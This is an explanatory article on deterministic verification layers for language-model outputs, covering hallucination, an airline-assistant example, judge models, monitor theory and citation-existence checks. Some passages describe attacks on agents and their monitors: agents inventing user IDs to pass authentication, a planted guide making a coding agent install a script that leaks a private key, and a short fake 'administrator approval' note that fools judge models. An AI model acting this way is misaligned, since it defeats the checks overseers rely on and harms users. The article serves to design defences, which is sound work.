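# Deterministic verification layers for the outputs of generative models

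## What a verification layer is and where it sits

A deterministic verification layer is ordinary software that sits between a generative model and the people or programs that receive its output. It applies fixed rules to each output, then passes the output on, changes it or withholds it. Each rule, or check, is code that always returns the same verdict for the same output, context and stored data. One check might confirm that a cited court case is in a database of real cases, and another might block a refund larger than the fare. Developers build these layers because large language models, the systems behind chatbots and AI agents, write false statements as fluently as true ones.

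### Why models write fluent falsehoods

Language models first learn by predicting the next word in a huge body of text, a stage called pretraining. OpenAI (2025) points out in *Why language models hallucinate* that this text doesn't label statements as true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows recurring patterns, but a person's birthday follows no pattern a model could learn.

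In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) turned this observation into a theorem. A pretrained model gives every possible sentence a probability, so it can be used to sort valid sentences from errors by setting a threshold. They proved that the model generates errors at a rate at least twice its error rate on that sorting task, apart from correction terms that are usually small. When facts follow no pattern, the model sorts them poorly and so must also make errors when it generates text. In a simplified setting, if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong, even if the text contains no mistakes. Models rarely get national capitals wrong, and these appear many times in the training text.

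Later stages of training remove many of these errors, but the usual way of scoring models undermines this by rewarding guesses. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can't lower the score. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong. OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer about half the questions. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it made nearly three times as many errors.

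Giving a model documents to work from reduces hallucination but does not eliminate it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) note in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, an earlier version of the same work, that their analysis also covers models that search and retrieve. A 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that legal research products built on retrieval still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. Those figures are for an older generation of products.

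In the best-known failure, the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, an injury suit against an airline, Judge P. Kevin Castel sanctioned two New York lawyers and their firm over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. One of them, "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines", had a well-formed citation, but the volume and page belonged to a different case. The fake opinion cited some real decisions, but they lacked the words it quoted or did not support its point. One of the lawyers admitted that he had searched for the full text of Varghese, failed to find it and relied on it before the court anyway.

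Hicks (2026), writing for the non-profit Free Law Project in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, reported that by November 2026 courts worldwide had issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, over 800 of them involving licensed lawyers. The count comes from *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that the researcher Damien Charlotin maintains. With some exceptions, the database includes only decisions in which the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, so it omits fabrications that no judge noticed.

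### Putting code after a fallible model

Because such errors persist, *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (Răduță, Velicu and colleagues, 2026) proposes accepting that the model will make mistakes and building the system around it so that no error reaches the user unnoticed. Its authors work for FlowX.AI, a software company, and its insurance example uses illustrative figures, not measurements. No set of checks can deliver everything the title promises, but it still makes sense to have a separate system check the model's output. Although checking can't teach a model a birthday it never learned, a few lines of code can compare the birthday in an answer with the one in a personnel file.

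The result of the comparison also has to determine what happens next. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a design for checking AI agents, makes it a condition of verification that the controlling program enforces the verdict and the model cannot ignore it. In the Varghese search, the lookup failed, as it should have, but nothing stopped the filing.

Checks need something definite to test, and four common features of current systems provide it. In retrieval, a program searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant passages into the model's input. Developers usually number the passages and instruct the model to add citation markers such as [2], which identify the passage behind a statement. Tying the answer to supplied text in this way is called grounding. Structured output is text in a fixed format, often JSON, with named fields that other software can read without interpreting prose.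 A tool call is a structured request that software perform an action, with named arguments. In *τ²-Bench* (2025), a test suite for customer-service agents, a typical call names the tool `get_customer_by_phone` and supplies a phone number. The model only writes the request and a separate program carries it out, so code between them can refuse it.

A single request then takes the following path:

1. Retrieve: a program finds the relevant passages and fetches stored records, such as the customer's booking.
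2. Generate: the model receives the question with this material and writes a draft.
3. Parse: code splits the draft into markers, quotations, record fields and proposed tool calls. A draft that will not split fails here.
4. Check: code compares each piece with the passages, the stored data or a rule.
5. Show, change or withhold: the layer releases the draft, repairs it, or holds it back and sends something else, such as a transfer to a human agent.

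An agent that uses several tools goes round this loop many times, because each proposed call needs its check before it runs.

### An airline assistant

A hypothetical airline support assistant can serve as an example. Its rules follow the airline policy of τ-bench (the predecessor of τ²-Bench), as reproduced in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025). The policy includes a warning that the booking software does not enforce the cancellation rules, so an assistant that misreads them can cancel a booking that is not eligible for cancellation.

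A silver-tier member writes that the airline has cancelled the return flight of a trip for two. The member wants to cancel the booking and asks what compensation is due. Both travellers have already flown the outbound leg. Retrieval returns five passages:

- [1] A customer may cancel within 24 hours of booking, or when the airline has cancelled the flight.
- [2] The assistant may cancel only a whole, unflown trip. If the customer has used any segment, transfer the case to a human agent.
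- [3] Refunds go to the original payment method in 5 to 7 business days.
- [4] A silver or gold member, an insured traveller or a business-class passenger who complains about a cancelled flight may receive a certificate for $100 per passenger.
- [5] If such a customer complains about a delayed flight and then changes or cancels the booking, the certificate is for $50 per passenger.

The model writes this draft:

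> Because we cancelled your flight, you can cancel the whole booking [1]. Under our policy, refunds go "to the original payment method in 2 to 3 business days" [3]. As a silver member you will also receive a certificate [4], and we will return your seat-selection fees [7].

It fills in a refund record:

`{"reservation_id": "R4821", "type": "certificate", "passengers": 2, "amount_usd": 300}`

And it proposes a call to `cancel_reservation`, one of the fourteen airline tools that *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) lists for τ²-Bench, with R4821 as the argument. (τ²-Bench itself lets an agent send a message or call a tool in one turn, never both; the draft combines them to keep the example short.)

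| Fault | Check that meets it | What the code compares |
|---|---|---|
| Marker [7] | Existence check on the marker | The number 7 with the list of supplied passages, 1 to 5 |
| "2 to 3 business days" | Quotation match | The quoted words with the text of passage [3] |
| Certificate for $300 | Recalculation | 300 with 100 × 2 passengers |
| Cancelling a part-flown trip | Gate, a check that allows or refuses a tool call before it runs | The booking's flown segments with the rule in passage [2] |

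Schema validation, which checks a record against a description of its fields and types, would not have caught the wrong amount, because 300 and 200 are both valid numbers.

The layer could now delete the clause with the bad marker, restore the true wording of the quotation, set the amount to 200 and block the cancellation, but the result would still be wrong. The draft's first sentence carries a valid marker, and passage [1] does contain the exception it relies on, but passage [2] rules out cancellation for this customer. A claim has support when a source, read properly, establishes it, and this sentence has none. None of the four checks tests for support, and a pass guarantees only what the code compared. If the layer repaired the listed faults and released the rest, the reply would promise the customer a cancellation that the layer's own gate had just blocked, so the safer course here is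 to withhold the whole draft and transfer the case.

### Code and a model as judge

A developer could instead give the draft and the passages to a second language model and ask whether the answer follows the policy. Afoud and Wu call this second model a judge and use it only for questions that program logic cannot settle. Program logic cannot settle whether passage [1] supports the draft's first sentence, for example. Afoud and Wu use the word "gate" for every deterministic check, not only for checks on tool calls.

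A judge model can give different verdicts on the same draft. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes part of this to the random sampling by which models choose words. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, measured other causes with a benchmark of 2,526 bibliography entries, some genuine and some fabricated or altered. They asked four models the same question in four wordings, and the share of genuine entries that a given model wrongly flagged varied by 10 to 37 percentage points across the wordings. Error rates also changed over time. With random sampling turned down to zero, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7.2% of genuine entries in May 2026 and 15.4% in September. Răduță and colleagues add that a judge tends to miss the same errors as the generator, so if retrieval fetches a convincing but wrong passage, both models may accept it.

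Code is not necessarily better than a model at detecting errors. On the same benchmark, a check that only looked up each entry's DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers assign to articles, flagged 21.8% of the bad entries and 4.3% of the genuine ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6, working from memory, flagged 91.6% of the bad entries and 16.1% of the genuine ones. The lookup checks only the DOI field, and many bad entries have no error there.

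Afoud and Wu write that "determinism buys repeatability, not correctness". If the airline's programmer had written the gate from passage [1] alone, it would let every customer cancel a part-flown trip whenever the airline had cancelled a flight, until somebody corrected the rule. A rule can also be sound but too narrow to catch an error. In one of Afoud and Wu's test runs, an agent had to work through a chain of four questions to reach the explorer Sebastian Cabot. It went wrong at the second step and ended at James Cook, even though each intermediate answer passed its checks, which required it to be non-empty, have the expected type and occur in a retrieved paragraph.

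Some systems combine the two methods, so only part of the process is deterministic. *From Clinical Judgment to Checkable Rules* (2026) describes a layer for a mental-health chatbot in which a language model answers factual questions about each reply and fixed rules turn the answers into a verdict. The model supplies fifteen of the sixteen facts, and code computes the other, which is whether the reply contains the US emergency and crisis numbers 911 and 988. The rules always return the same verdict for the same facts, but the model may give different answers about the same reply.

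### Measuring a layer

Suppose the airline runs 1,000 drafts through its layer, and staff then read every one to establish which were bad. The counts here are invented:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Good drafts | 19 | 931 | 950 |

The detection rate is the share of bad drafts that the layer flags (40 of 50, or 80%). The false positive rate is the share of good drafts that it flags (19 of 950, or 2%). Precision is the share of flagged drafts that are bad (40 of 59, or 68%). The ten bad drafts that passed every check are called escapes.

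Precision depends on how common bad drafts are. If only 5 drafts in 1,000 were bad, the same layer would catch 4 of them and raise about 20 false alarms, so its precision would fall to about 17%. Kim and colleagues made this calculation for reference checkers, assuming that 2% of citations are hallucinated. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrongly flagged only 5% of genuine entries, would have a precision of about 16%. DeepSeek-V3.2 caught 91% of the bad entries but also flagged 70% of the genuine ones, so fewer than one flag in 35 would be right. Kim and colleagues conclude that, because a person has to review each flag, the false positive rate largely determines whether a checker is practical to use.

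Escapes are harder to count. Staff who read only the flagged drafts can work out the layer's precision, but they won't see the ten bad drafts that passed. To find those, someone has to read a sample of the drafts that passed.

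## Choosing what code can check and stating what a pass guarantees

The four checks in the airline example addressed faults in an existing draft. A developer has to choose checks before any draft exists, and the written policy is the place to start.

### Turning requirements into yes-or-no functions

1. List the requirements, and split any sentence that contains more than one.
2. Restate each requirement as a function that returns yes or no. Name everything the function reads: the output, the context (the conversation, the retrieved passages, the login) and the stored data.
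3. Set aside any requirement on which two careful people could read the same inputs and still disagree. It needs a judge model or a person.

The functions are often short. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes gates on tool calls that are small Python functions that use a call's arguments and the database. The table applies the procedure to five requirements for the airline assistant. Four of them follow examples in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, a study of rule-based guardrails by Hong, She and colleagues (2026).

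| Requirement | Yes-or-no function | Inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel only a wholly unflown trip | No segment of the booking has the status "flown" | Tool call, booking |
| Cancel a booking only for its owner | The booking's owner is the logged-in user | Tool call, login, booking |
| Pay $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight | The amount equals 100 × the passengers on the booking | Refund record, booking |
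| Offer compensation only if the customer explicitly asks | None without judgment | |
| Give no information that did not come from the user or the tools | None for the whole requirement | |

Where a function gets its inputs affects which errors it can catch. The certificate check has to take the number of passengers from the booking. If it took the number from the model's own refund record, a record with three passengers and $300 would pass even when the booking was for two. The ownership check has the same weakness if the model supplies the user's identity. Hong and colleagues' version added a user ID argument to the cancellation tool, and the agent filled it in. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents tested on τ-bench that got past authentication checks by making up user identifiers. Taking the ID from the login session prevents this.

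The compensation rule fails step 3 because people can disagree about what counts as an explicit request. Hong and colleagues suggest a cruder rule that code can apply, which blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly "compensation". The member in the example asked what compensation was due, which is an explicit request on any reading, but the message would not match because it contains other words. The assistant would have to ask the member to type the single word. The airline may accept that, but somebody should approve it as a new requirement.

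Code can check parts of the last requirement, such as whether a citation marker points to a supplied passage. The developer should record the rest as unchecked, or colleagues may later assume that the layer enforces the whole requirement.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

Let *y* be an output, *c* the context and *s* the stored data at the moment of checking. Let V be all the checks together, so that V passes only when every one of them passes. The layer's guarantee is then:

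> For every displayed output *y*, V(*y*, *c*, *s*) = pass.

This does not mean that *y* is true. The first sentence of the airline draft, which promises the cancellation, would pass V on its own and still be false.

Even when code can express a requirement, such as cancelling only unflown trips, a pass establishes that the requirement was met only under four assumptions. One is that the rule is correct. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file, which works only if its definition of "send" covers every way of sending a message, including any buried deep in the system. The airline's gate has the same problem if a tool for changing flights can also remove them from a booking.

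The data must also be complete and current. If the booking system records departures an hour late, the gate will allow a customer to cancel a flight already in the air. The parser must be correct too, because a check can test only what the parser extracts. If the parser recognises straight quotation marks but not curly ones, a misquotation in curly marks never reaches the quotation check, and the draft passes.

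The last assumption is that no output can reach the user or a tool without passing through the check. Security engineers call this complete mediation, a principle that *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) traces to Saltzer and Schroeder in 1975. Complete mediation is hard to establish. *Governed MCP* (2026) presents an operating-system gateway for agents' tool calls. Its author at first claimed "123 paths, 100% mediated", but later withdrew the claim and disclosed six ungated paths among the system calls.

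Developers can reduce the risk by removing the other routes. *Stop Means Stop* (2026) reports running an agent's tools in an isolated network where the gate was the only reachable exit. When a tool tried to connect directly to the outside, the operating system blocked the connection. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) argue in *KAIROS* that an agent that can write and run its own scripts needs this kind of isolation, because a monitor attached to the list of tools covers only the calls the agent declares.

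A layer that withholds everything satisfies the guarantee, so Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, require a monitor to be both sound and transparent. A monitor is sound if everything it lets through obeys the policy, so an escape is a failure of soundness. It is transparent if it preserves whatever already obeyed the policy, so a false positive is a failure of transparency.

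### What a monitor can enforce

Monitors cannot enforce some policies, however well they are programmed. Schneider studied monitors that watch a running program step by step and halt it when the next step would violate a policy. Such a monitor can judge a run only by its steps so far. Because the program might stop at any moment, the monitor cannot let a bad partial run continue in the hope that a later step will fix it. It must reject any run it rejects after a finite number of steps.

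A halting monitor can therefore enforce only safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens. A policy is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite beginning that no continuation can make satisfy the policy. Schneider's rule about files and messages is a safety property, and a machine with two states can enforce it. Reading a file moves the machine from the first state to the second, which has no transition for sending, so an attempt to send halts the program.

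"The airline refunds every cancelled booking within seven business days" is a safety property, because a violation shows on the eighth business day. "The airline eventually refunds every cancelled booking" is not, because a refund could always arrive later, so no finite record proves a violation. A monitor that can only halt the program cannot enforce even the seven-day limit because, as Schneider points out about time limits in general, halting the program does not stop time from passing.

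Ligatti and colleagues showed that a monitor that can suppress and insert actions can enforce more policies than one that can only halt the program. They model the more capable monitor as an edit automaton. It can hold back a series of actions while the program continues, then release them once the series as a whole is valid. For example, a policy might require every program that takes any action to eventually record an audit. A monitor that can only halt the program would have to stop its first action, because a run without an audit is invalid at that point. An edit automaton stores the actions until the audit arrives and then releases them all.

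Ligatti and colleagues proved that edit automata can enforce what they call renewal properties, provided that code can decide whether any finite run is valid and that doing nothing is valid. In a renewal property, an endless run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings are valid. The class contains every safety property and some other policies, such as the audit rule. The method fails when the monitor needs a result from the outside world before it can judge the action that produces it. For example, a monitor cannot wait for the reply to an email before deciding whether to send the email.

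### Holding back text and streaming it

A chatbot's reply always ends, if only because developers cap its length, and when all runs are finite, every policy is a renewal property. A layer that stores the whole reply and then releases or withholds it acts as an edit automaton. It can therefore enforce any rule that code can decide from the finished text, the context and the data, including rules that are not safety properties. This works only if sending no reply is acceptable, which the airline can ensure by transferring the case to a human agent.

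Many products instead stream words to the user as the model generates them, which makes the wait feel shorter. Suppose the airline requires a citation marker after every refund time. When the model has written "5 to 7 business days" but not yet "[3]", the text breaks the rule, even though the finished sentence will obey it. A layer that streams must either stop a good reply or show words before it can judge them. The airline draft starts with the mistaken promise of a cancellation and ends with the marker to a nonexistent passage. A member reading the stream would have seen the promise before the layer reached a fault that justified withholding the draft, and deleting the text afterwards would not change that.

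If each check needs only a single sentence, a developer can compromise by checking and releasing the output one sentence at a time. The guarantee then covers every displayed sentence, but the layer cannot enforce a rule that compares an early sentence with a later one.

Commercial tools offer both arrangements. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode that stores and scans each chunk of a reply before sending it, and an asynchronous mode that sends chunks immediately and scans them in the background. The asynchronous mode cannot mask sensitive information, and users may see inappropriate content until the scan finishes. The default mode is safer, but it can still release early chunks before later ones are generated. OpenAI's guardrail library waits by default until all checks have finished. OpenAI's *Streaming vs Blocking* warns that violating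 content "may briefly appear" when streaming is on.

Some monitors try to predict the verdict on a full reply from only part of it. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trained a classifier to recognise harmful replies early. After reading 18% of the tokens on average, it achieved at least 95% of the performance of classifiers that read the whole text. Harmful replies often show signs of harm near the start, but the earlier text gives no sign of a wrong refund amount in the last sentence. A prediction also cannot support a guarantee about every output.

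Holding back is harder with actions, because an agent often needs the result of one step to choose the next. Hempel and colleagues' monitor handles this by deferring decisions. It applies a doubtful file change to a copy that only the agent can see, and it stalls an outgoing request if the agent can continue without the answer. If the agent needs the real answer, the monitor must decide before sending the request. In their example, a planted guide leads a coding agent to install a script that runs whenever the agent saves its work to the repository. The installation looks like ordinary set-up, so the monitor defers its decision. When the script later tries to send out a private key, the monitor blocks the transfer and discards the script.

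The monitor guarantees that every effect passes through it, that no effect becomes irreversible before release, and that no refused effect becomes visible outside. These guarantees assume that the agent has no other channels to the outside world, the host machine and the monitor are sound, and the company supplying the model does not collude with an attacker. They do not cover whether the monitor releases the right effects, because a language model decides the deferred cases by default. The monitor also does not hold the agent's text replies to the user, and Hempel and colleagues do not address harm from that text.

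### A theory for agents that use tools

Most gates on tool calls must decide immediately. For example, they must allow or block a payment before it happens, and nobody can take it back afterwards. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out what such gates can achieve. The running example is an assistant with email and payment tools and three policies: never email personal data to an unapproved recipient, never exceed a daily cap on transfers to any one recipient, and send nothing after the user revokes access.

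Ray first assumes that every yes-or-no query the gate makes returns a correct answer. Under that assumption, a deterministic gate can enforce a policy soundly and transparently if and only if the policy is a safety property and every permitted history can be recognised by a simple machine with a fixed set of states, some stored values and a counter for each key. For the transfer cap, the machine keeps one counter per recipient per day. The machine serves as the gate and blocks any action that would put it in a bad state.

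A gate can be both sound and transparent only if the policy it enforces is a safety property. If the policy is not a safety property, some endless bad run has only finite beginnings that are also beginnings of good runs. A transparent gate has to allow each step of this run, because the steps so far might still lead to a good run. It therefore allows the whole bad run, so it is not sound.

Ray proves that these gates are weaker than edit automata, using the policy that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. An edit automaton can store the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate has to decide at once. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it disrupts any run that would have complied. Letting the gate substitute a different action does not enable it to enforce any more policies.

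Ray also asks whether software can analyse a set of rules before anyone uses it, starting with whether the rules can ever block anything. No program can answer this for every rule set if the rule language has two counters that can go up and down and be tested for zero, because such counters can simulate any computer program. A program can always answer the question if counters only go up, each belongs to one key, and rules compare them only with constants. That restricted language can still express spending caps, quotas and a ban on sending after revocation, so a developer who wants to check a policy automatically has good reason to stay within it.

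Deciding whether an email contains personal data takes a fallible judge, for which the theory offers only statistical results. For a single decision, there is a best possible trade-off between missed violations and false blocks, and no combination of judges using the same information can beat it. To keep the chance of a violation during an episode of up to *H* steps at or below δ, a developer can use known violations to set the judge's threshold so that the miss rate per step is at most δ/*H*. For ten steps and a 5% limit, that is 0.5%. The calculation assumes that violations in deployment resemble the ones used to set the threshold. The limit holds on average over episodes and calibration samples, so a judge calibrated on one particular sample can do worse.

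A developer can always meet a limit on missed violations by blocking everything. Ray tested 23 judges on 132 instructions, 35 of them violations, from AgentDojo, a benchmark for attacks that plant instructions in an agent's data. At a 5% limit for a single decision, every judge's threshold blocked everything. The sample size explains this better than the quality of the judges. With *n* known violations, the standard calibration method adds 1/(*n* + 1) to its estimate of the miss rate, so it needs at least 19 violations to certify 5%, even for a judge that misses none. Ray calibrated on halves of the data, each with only 17 or 18. At a 10% limit, certification was possible, but the judge Gemma-2-9B wrongly blocked 78% of legitimate instructions while missing 1% of violations.

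Attackers can break the assumption that future violations resemble past ones. Ray added a 16-token note about an administrator's prior approval to the text that the judges read. For 8 of 11 judges, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points.

Blocking an action can also change what the agent does next. Ray ran one agent on 389 tasks with and without a gate based on a mid-sized judge. On 29 tasks, attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, and on 22 others, they succeeded only when it was present. Logs from an agent running without a gate therefore cannot show how the agent will behave with one.

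Ray uses "certified" throughout to mean either that a gate enforces a policy given correct answers to fixed questions, or that average risk stays below a limit under stated statistical assumptions. Ray says explicitly that it does not mean "universal semantic safety". A deterministic layer can offer the first guarantee, which holds only if the layer's data and parser produce correct answers.

### How much of a policy code can enforce

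Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for the security and safety of agents and found that 61% stated no requirements. Another 24% stated only goals with undefined terms, such as refusing anything "unsafe". Only seven benchmarks had rules that someone could check against an agent's actions.

From these they took the policies of τ²-Bench (120 sentences) and CAR-bench, a test of in-car voice assistants (18 sentences), and treated each sentence as a candidate requirement. To cover medicine, they added MedAgentBench, which tests assistants that handle medical records. It had no safety policy, so they had language models write one. GPT-5.2 drafted 50 requirements, and an automated hazard analysis produced 5,138 more candidates. Sampling, merging and splitting reduced these candidates to 38, for a total of 88 medical requirements.

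The researchers then labelled each requirement by hand as out of scope, enforceable by rules or probably not enforceable. They labelled background statements such as "User's profile contains their email" as out of scope. For each enforceable requirement, one author wrote the rule and tested it on the benchmark's data.

| Policy | In scope | Enforceable by rules | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | 51 | 42 | 82% |
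| CAR-bench | 18 | 17 | 94% |
| MedAgentBench | 57 | 34 | 60% |
| All three | 126 | 93 | 74% |

The share is 86% for the two policies that people wrote, so the machine-written medical policy lowers the headline figure. Three policies are a small sample for any general percentage, and two of them come from benchmarks chosen because their rules were verifiable. A company with a policy of vague goals would probably have a lower share until it rewrites them.

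About two thirds of the enforceable requirements could be enforced just by checking a tool call's arguments against stored data, such as whether the user owns the ticket. Adding fixed output formats, confirmation prompts written in code and fixed reply templates raised the share of requirements covered to 95%. The remaining five requirements, all medical, needed rules about the order of events or about where information may flow.

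The requirements that rules could not enforce concerned tone (such as staying neutral), banned unsupported information, prescribed the order of a conversation, or relied on common sense. For these, Hong and colleagues suggest using judge models or redesigning the system. To have the customer's details collected before the trip's details, for example, a developer could give each stage to a separate agent.

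They also tested the rules in use. When the policy was only in the prompt, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% of τ²-Bench's airline tasks, and the older GPT-4o did so in 52%. Newer models may do better. With the rules in code, the rate fell to zero, but it had to, because the researchers used the same rules to block calls and to count violations. The change in task success is more informative. GPT-5's success rate rose from 59% to 72% on CAR-bench but barely changed on the airline tasks, from 68% to 70%. The researchers think a blocked call helps because the agent can see from the error message what to correct.

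### Whether the checkable questions are the important ones

These results support using code for every question that code can settle. Hong and colleagues argue that leaving such a question to a model adds risk for little benefit. Ray's test showed that a persuasive note can change a judge model's verdict on a payment. Code that compares two user IDs gives the same result whatever the note says. When a rule fails, a developer can find the faulty line and correct it for every later case. Using code also leaves fewer questions for judge models and human reviewers.

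One objection is that the easily checked questions may not be the important ones. The study counts all sentences equally, though they differ greatly in importance. For example, the τ²-Bench policy forbids the agent to provide information that did not come from the user or the tools. This is only one of the 51 sentences, but it covers every factual statement the agent makes, and rules cannot enforce it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* similarly finds that most existing systems verify the safety of single actions, but none reliably ensures the safety of a whole task at scale.

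Relying on code alone can also make an agent less useful where a decision needs judgment. On AgentDojo, an agent using Hempel and colleagues' monitor completed 85.1% of ordinary tasks when a language model decided the doubtful cases. That fell to 42.7%, with no measurable gain in security, when the monitor refused everything its written policy could not approve.

The objection is a good reason not to judge a layer by the share of requirements it automates, but it doesn't justify using a model to answer a question that code can answer. A developer can address the objection by ranking the requirements by how much harm a violation would do before sorting them into checkable and uncheckable. If code can't check for a harmful violation, the developer may be able to take the choice away from the model. For example, the airline could have code state the cancellation terms by filling in a fixed template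 from the booking, so that the model never writes them.

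## Checking that cited sources exist

An existence check looks for a cited source in a list or database. It is most reliable when the model may cite only passages that the application gave it. The airline assistant received five passages, so any marker outside 1 to 5 is wrong, and code can detect this without outside data. When a model cites a research paper or a court case from memory, code has to search an external database, and a failed search may mean only that the database doesn't include that source.

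### Citing from a closed list

Code finds each marker, splits it into numbers and keeps the numbers on the list. In Python, with `n` supplied passages:

```python
MARKER = re.compile(r"\[(\d+(?:\s*,\s*\d+)*)\]")

def clean(text, n):
    def fix(m):
        ids = [int(x) for x in m.group(1).split(",")]
        good = [i for i in ids if 1 <= i <= n]
        return "[" + ", ".join(map(str, good)) + "]" if good else "[?]"
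    return MARKER.sub(fix, text)
```

With five passages, this turns [2, 7] into [2] and [7] into [?], which later code can use to detect that a sentence has lost its only citation. The pattern does not match a range such as [2–7], so the bad number would pass. A second test should therefore withhold any draft in which square brackets still contain digits in a form the parser does not recognise. The model may also copy a footnote marker such as [3] from a policy page, and the copy will look like a valid citation of passage 3. Stripping such markers from the passages before prompting the model prevents this.

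If the answer ends with a list of sources, code should write the list. The model supplies only the numbers, and code takes each title and link from the retrieval record. A model that writes its own list can put the wrong link beside the right number, which a membership test won't detect. *Guarantees*, the documentation of the citation library citeformer, describes this design. The library generates the list and the markers together, so every marker has an entry and vice versa.

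Deleting a bad marker can make an answer more misleading. In the airline draft, removing only [7] would leave the promise "we will return your seat-selection fees" without the strange citation number that might have made a reader suspicious. Deleting the whole clause is safer, as is withholding the draft if the answer depends on that clause. When [2, 7] becomes [2], the sentence still has a citation, but part of it may depend on the nonexistent source. The layer should keep such a sentence only if something else confirms that passage 2 supports all of it.

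A developer can also prevent a model from generating citation markers for unlisted sources. For models running on the developer's own hardware, citeformer blocks every token that would name an unlisted source. For models from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, it sends a schema that permits only the listed numbers, and the provider rejects anything else. One test used a prompt with instructions to cite [7] and [8] when only six sources existed. The model always did so without the constraint and could not do so with it.

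Some providers build this in. Anthropic's *Citations* describes a feature that splits supplied documents into sentences. The model writes its citations in an internal format, and code converts each one into a document number and a location, then copies the cited words from the document. Anthropic states that the citations are "guaranteed to contain valid pointers to the provided documents", but this does not guarantee that the output will contain any citations. When developers use the feature to extract record fields, Anthropic tells them to check that each field has a value and at least one citation, and warns that a prompt asking only for JSON may produce few citations or none.

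Preventing invalid markers also hides a sign that the model may have invented a fact. A model that would have written [7] beside an invented fact must now choose a number from 1 to 5 or leave the marker out, and any number it chooses passes the check. According to citeformer, requiring a citation in every sentence forces the model to cite irrelevant passages when retrieval found nothing better. That setting also cuts sentences off at 240 characters by default, sometimes in mid-clause. It is therefore better to let the model leave sentences uncited and have code flag them. Removing invalid markers after generation also lets the developer count them and notice when the model starts to invent more.

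### Finding a reference in an outside database

For references from memory there is no complete list. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, had four language models write academic paragraphs with references and put all 17,443 references through the same procedure:

1. Parse: rules split the reference into title, authors, venue, year and DOI.
2. Resolve: if there is a DOI, code fetches its record from Crossref, a registry of publishers' DOIs.
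3. Search: code looks up the title in Crossref and in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine, and takes up to five candidates from each.
4. Score: code compares each candidate with the reference.
5. Label: the best score determines the verdict.

The score is

*s* = 0.60*t* + 0.20*a* + 0.15*y* + 0.05*v*

where *t* is the similarity of the titles, *a* the overlap of authors' last names, *y* the agreement of the years (1 if exact, 0.5 if one year off, otherwise 0) and *v* the similarity of the venues. A score of at least 0.85 means "Existing", and 0.60 up to 0.85 means "Unresolved". A lower score, or no candidate at all, means "Fabricated".

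Unresolved, the middle verdict, was the most common in most of the tests, at 36% to 61% of references. Zhao and colleagues checked 100 references by hand. Of the 32 labelled Existing, 31 were real. Of the 33 labelled Fabricated, 29 were fabricated and two were real. The 35 labelled Unresolved included 16 fabrications and four real works, and the researchers could not settle the other 15. A layer that released unresolved references would therefore let many fabrications through, while one that labelled them all fake would be wrong about some real papers. A chatbot can omit unresolved references from its answer, but a journal would need a person to check them.

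A weighted sum can pass a reference whose listed authors are all wrong. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) audited research on computing education, where a manual check of 464 suspect references confirmed 30 as hallucinated. One of them had a real title and the right venue, but all four authors were wrong and no paper started on the page it gave. If the year was right, Zhao and colleagues' formula gives it 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80, which is Unresolved. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) used weights of 0.6 for the title and 0.2 each for the authors and year, and counted scores of at least 80 out of 100 as confirmed. The same reference would then score exactly 80 and pass. A separate rule that at least one author must match would catch it whatever the total.

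Thresholds for matching titles need similar care. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity of two titles by how many characters had to change to turn one into the other, and set the threshold at 0.9. They chose it by comparing references in real papers, of which only 0.4% scored 0.9 or lower, with references generated by language models, of which 50.3% did. This threshold allows fewer changed characters in a short title than in a long one. "Attention Is All You Want" differs from the real title, which ends in "Need", by four characters out of 25, so its similarity is 0.84 and it fails. Four changed characters in an 80-character title give a similarity of 0.95, which passes.

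### What HALLMARK measured

Kim and colleagues built HALLMARK, the benchmark whose results on judge models appeared earlier, to compare reference checkers on the same data. Its 2,526 entries include 1,036 genuine ones, mostly for papers at five machine-learning conferences between 2021 and 2023. The researchers made most of the bad entries by altering genuine ones according to fixed rules. They had language models invent others, wrote some by hand to evade checkers and took 108 from real incidents. The bad entries fall into 14 types:

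| Difficulty | Types of error |
|---|---|
| Easy: one lookup or none | DOI that does not resolve; invented venue; placeholder authors such as "John Doe"; year in the future |
| Medium: compare several fields | Real authors with an invented title; wrong venue; wrong authors; preprint cited as a conference paper; real DOI with invented details; details merged from several papers; authors missing from the list |
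| Hard: search several sources or tell near-duplicates apart | Title wrong by a word or two; realistic but wholly invented entry; preprint with the wrong venue and year |

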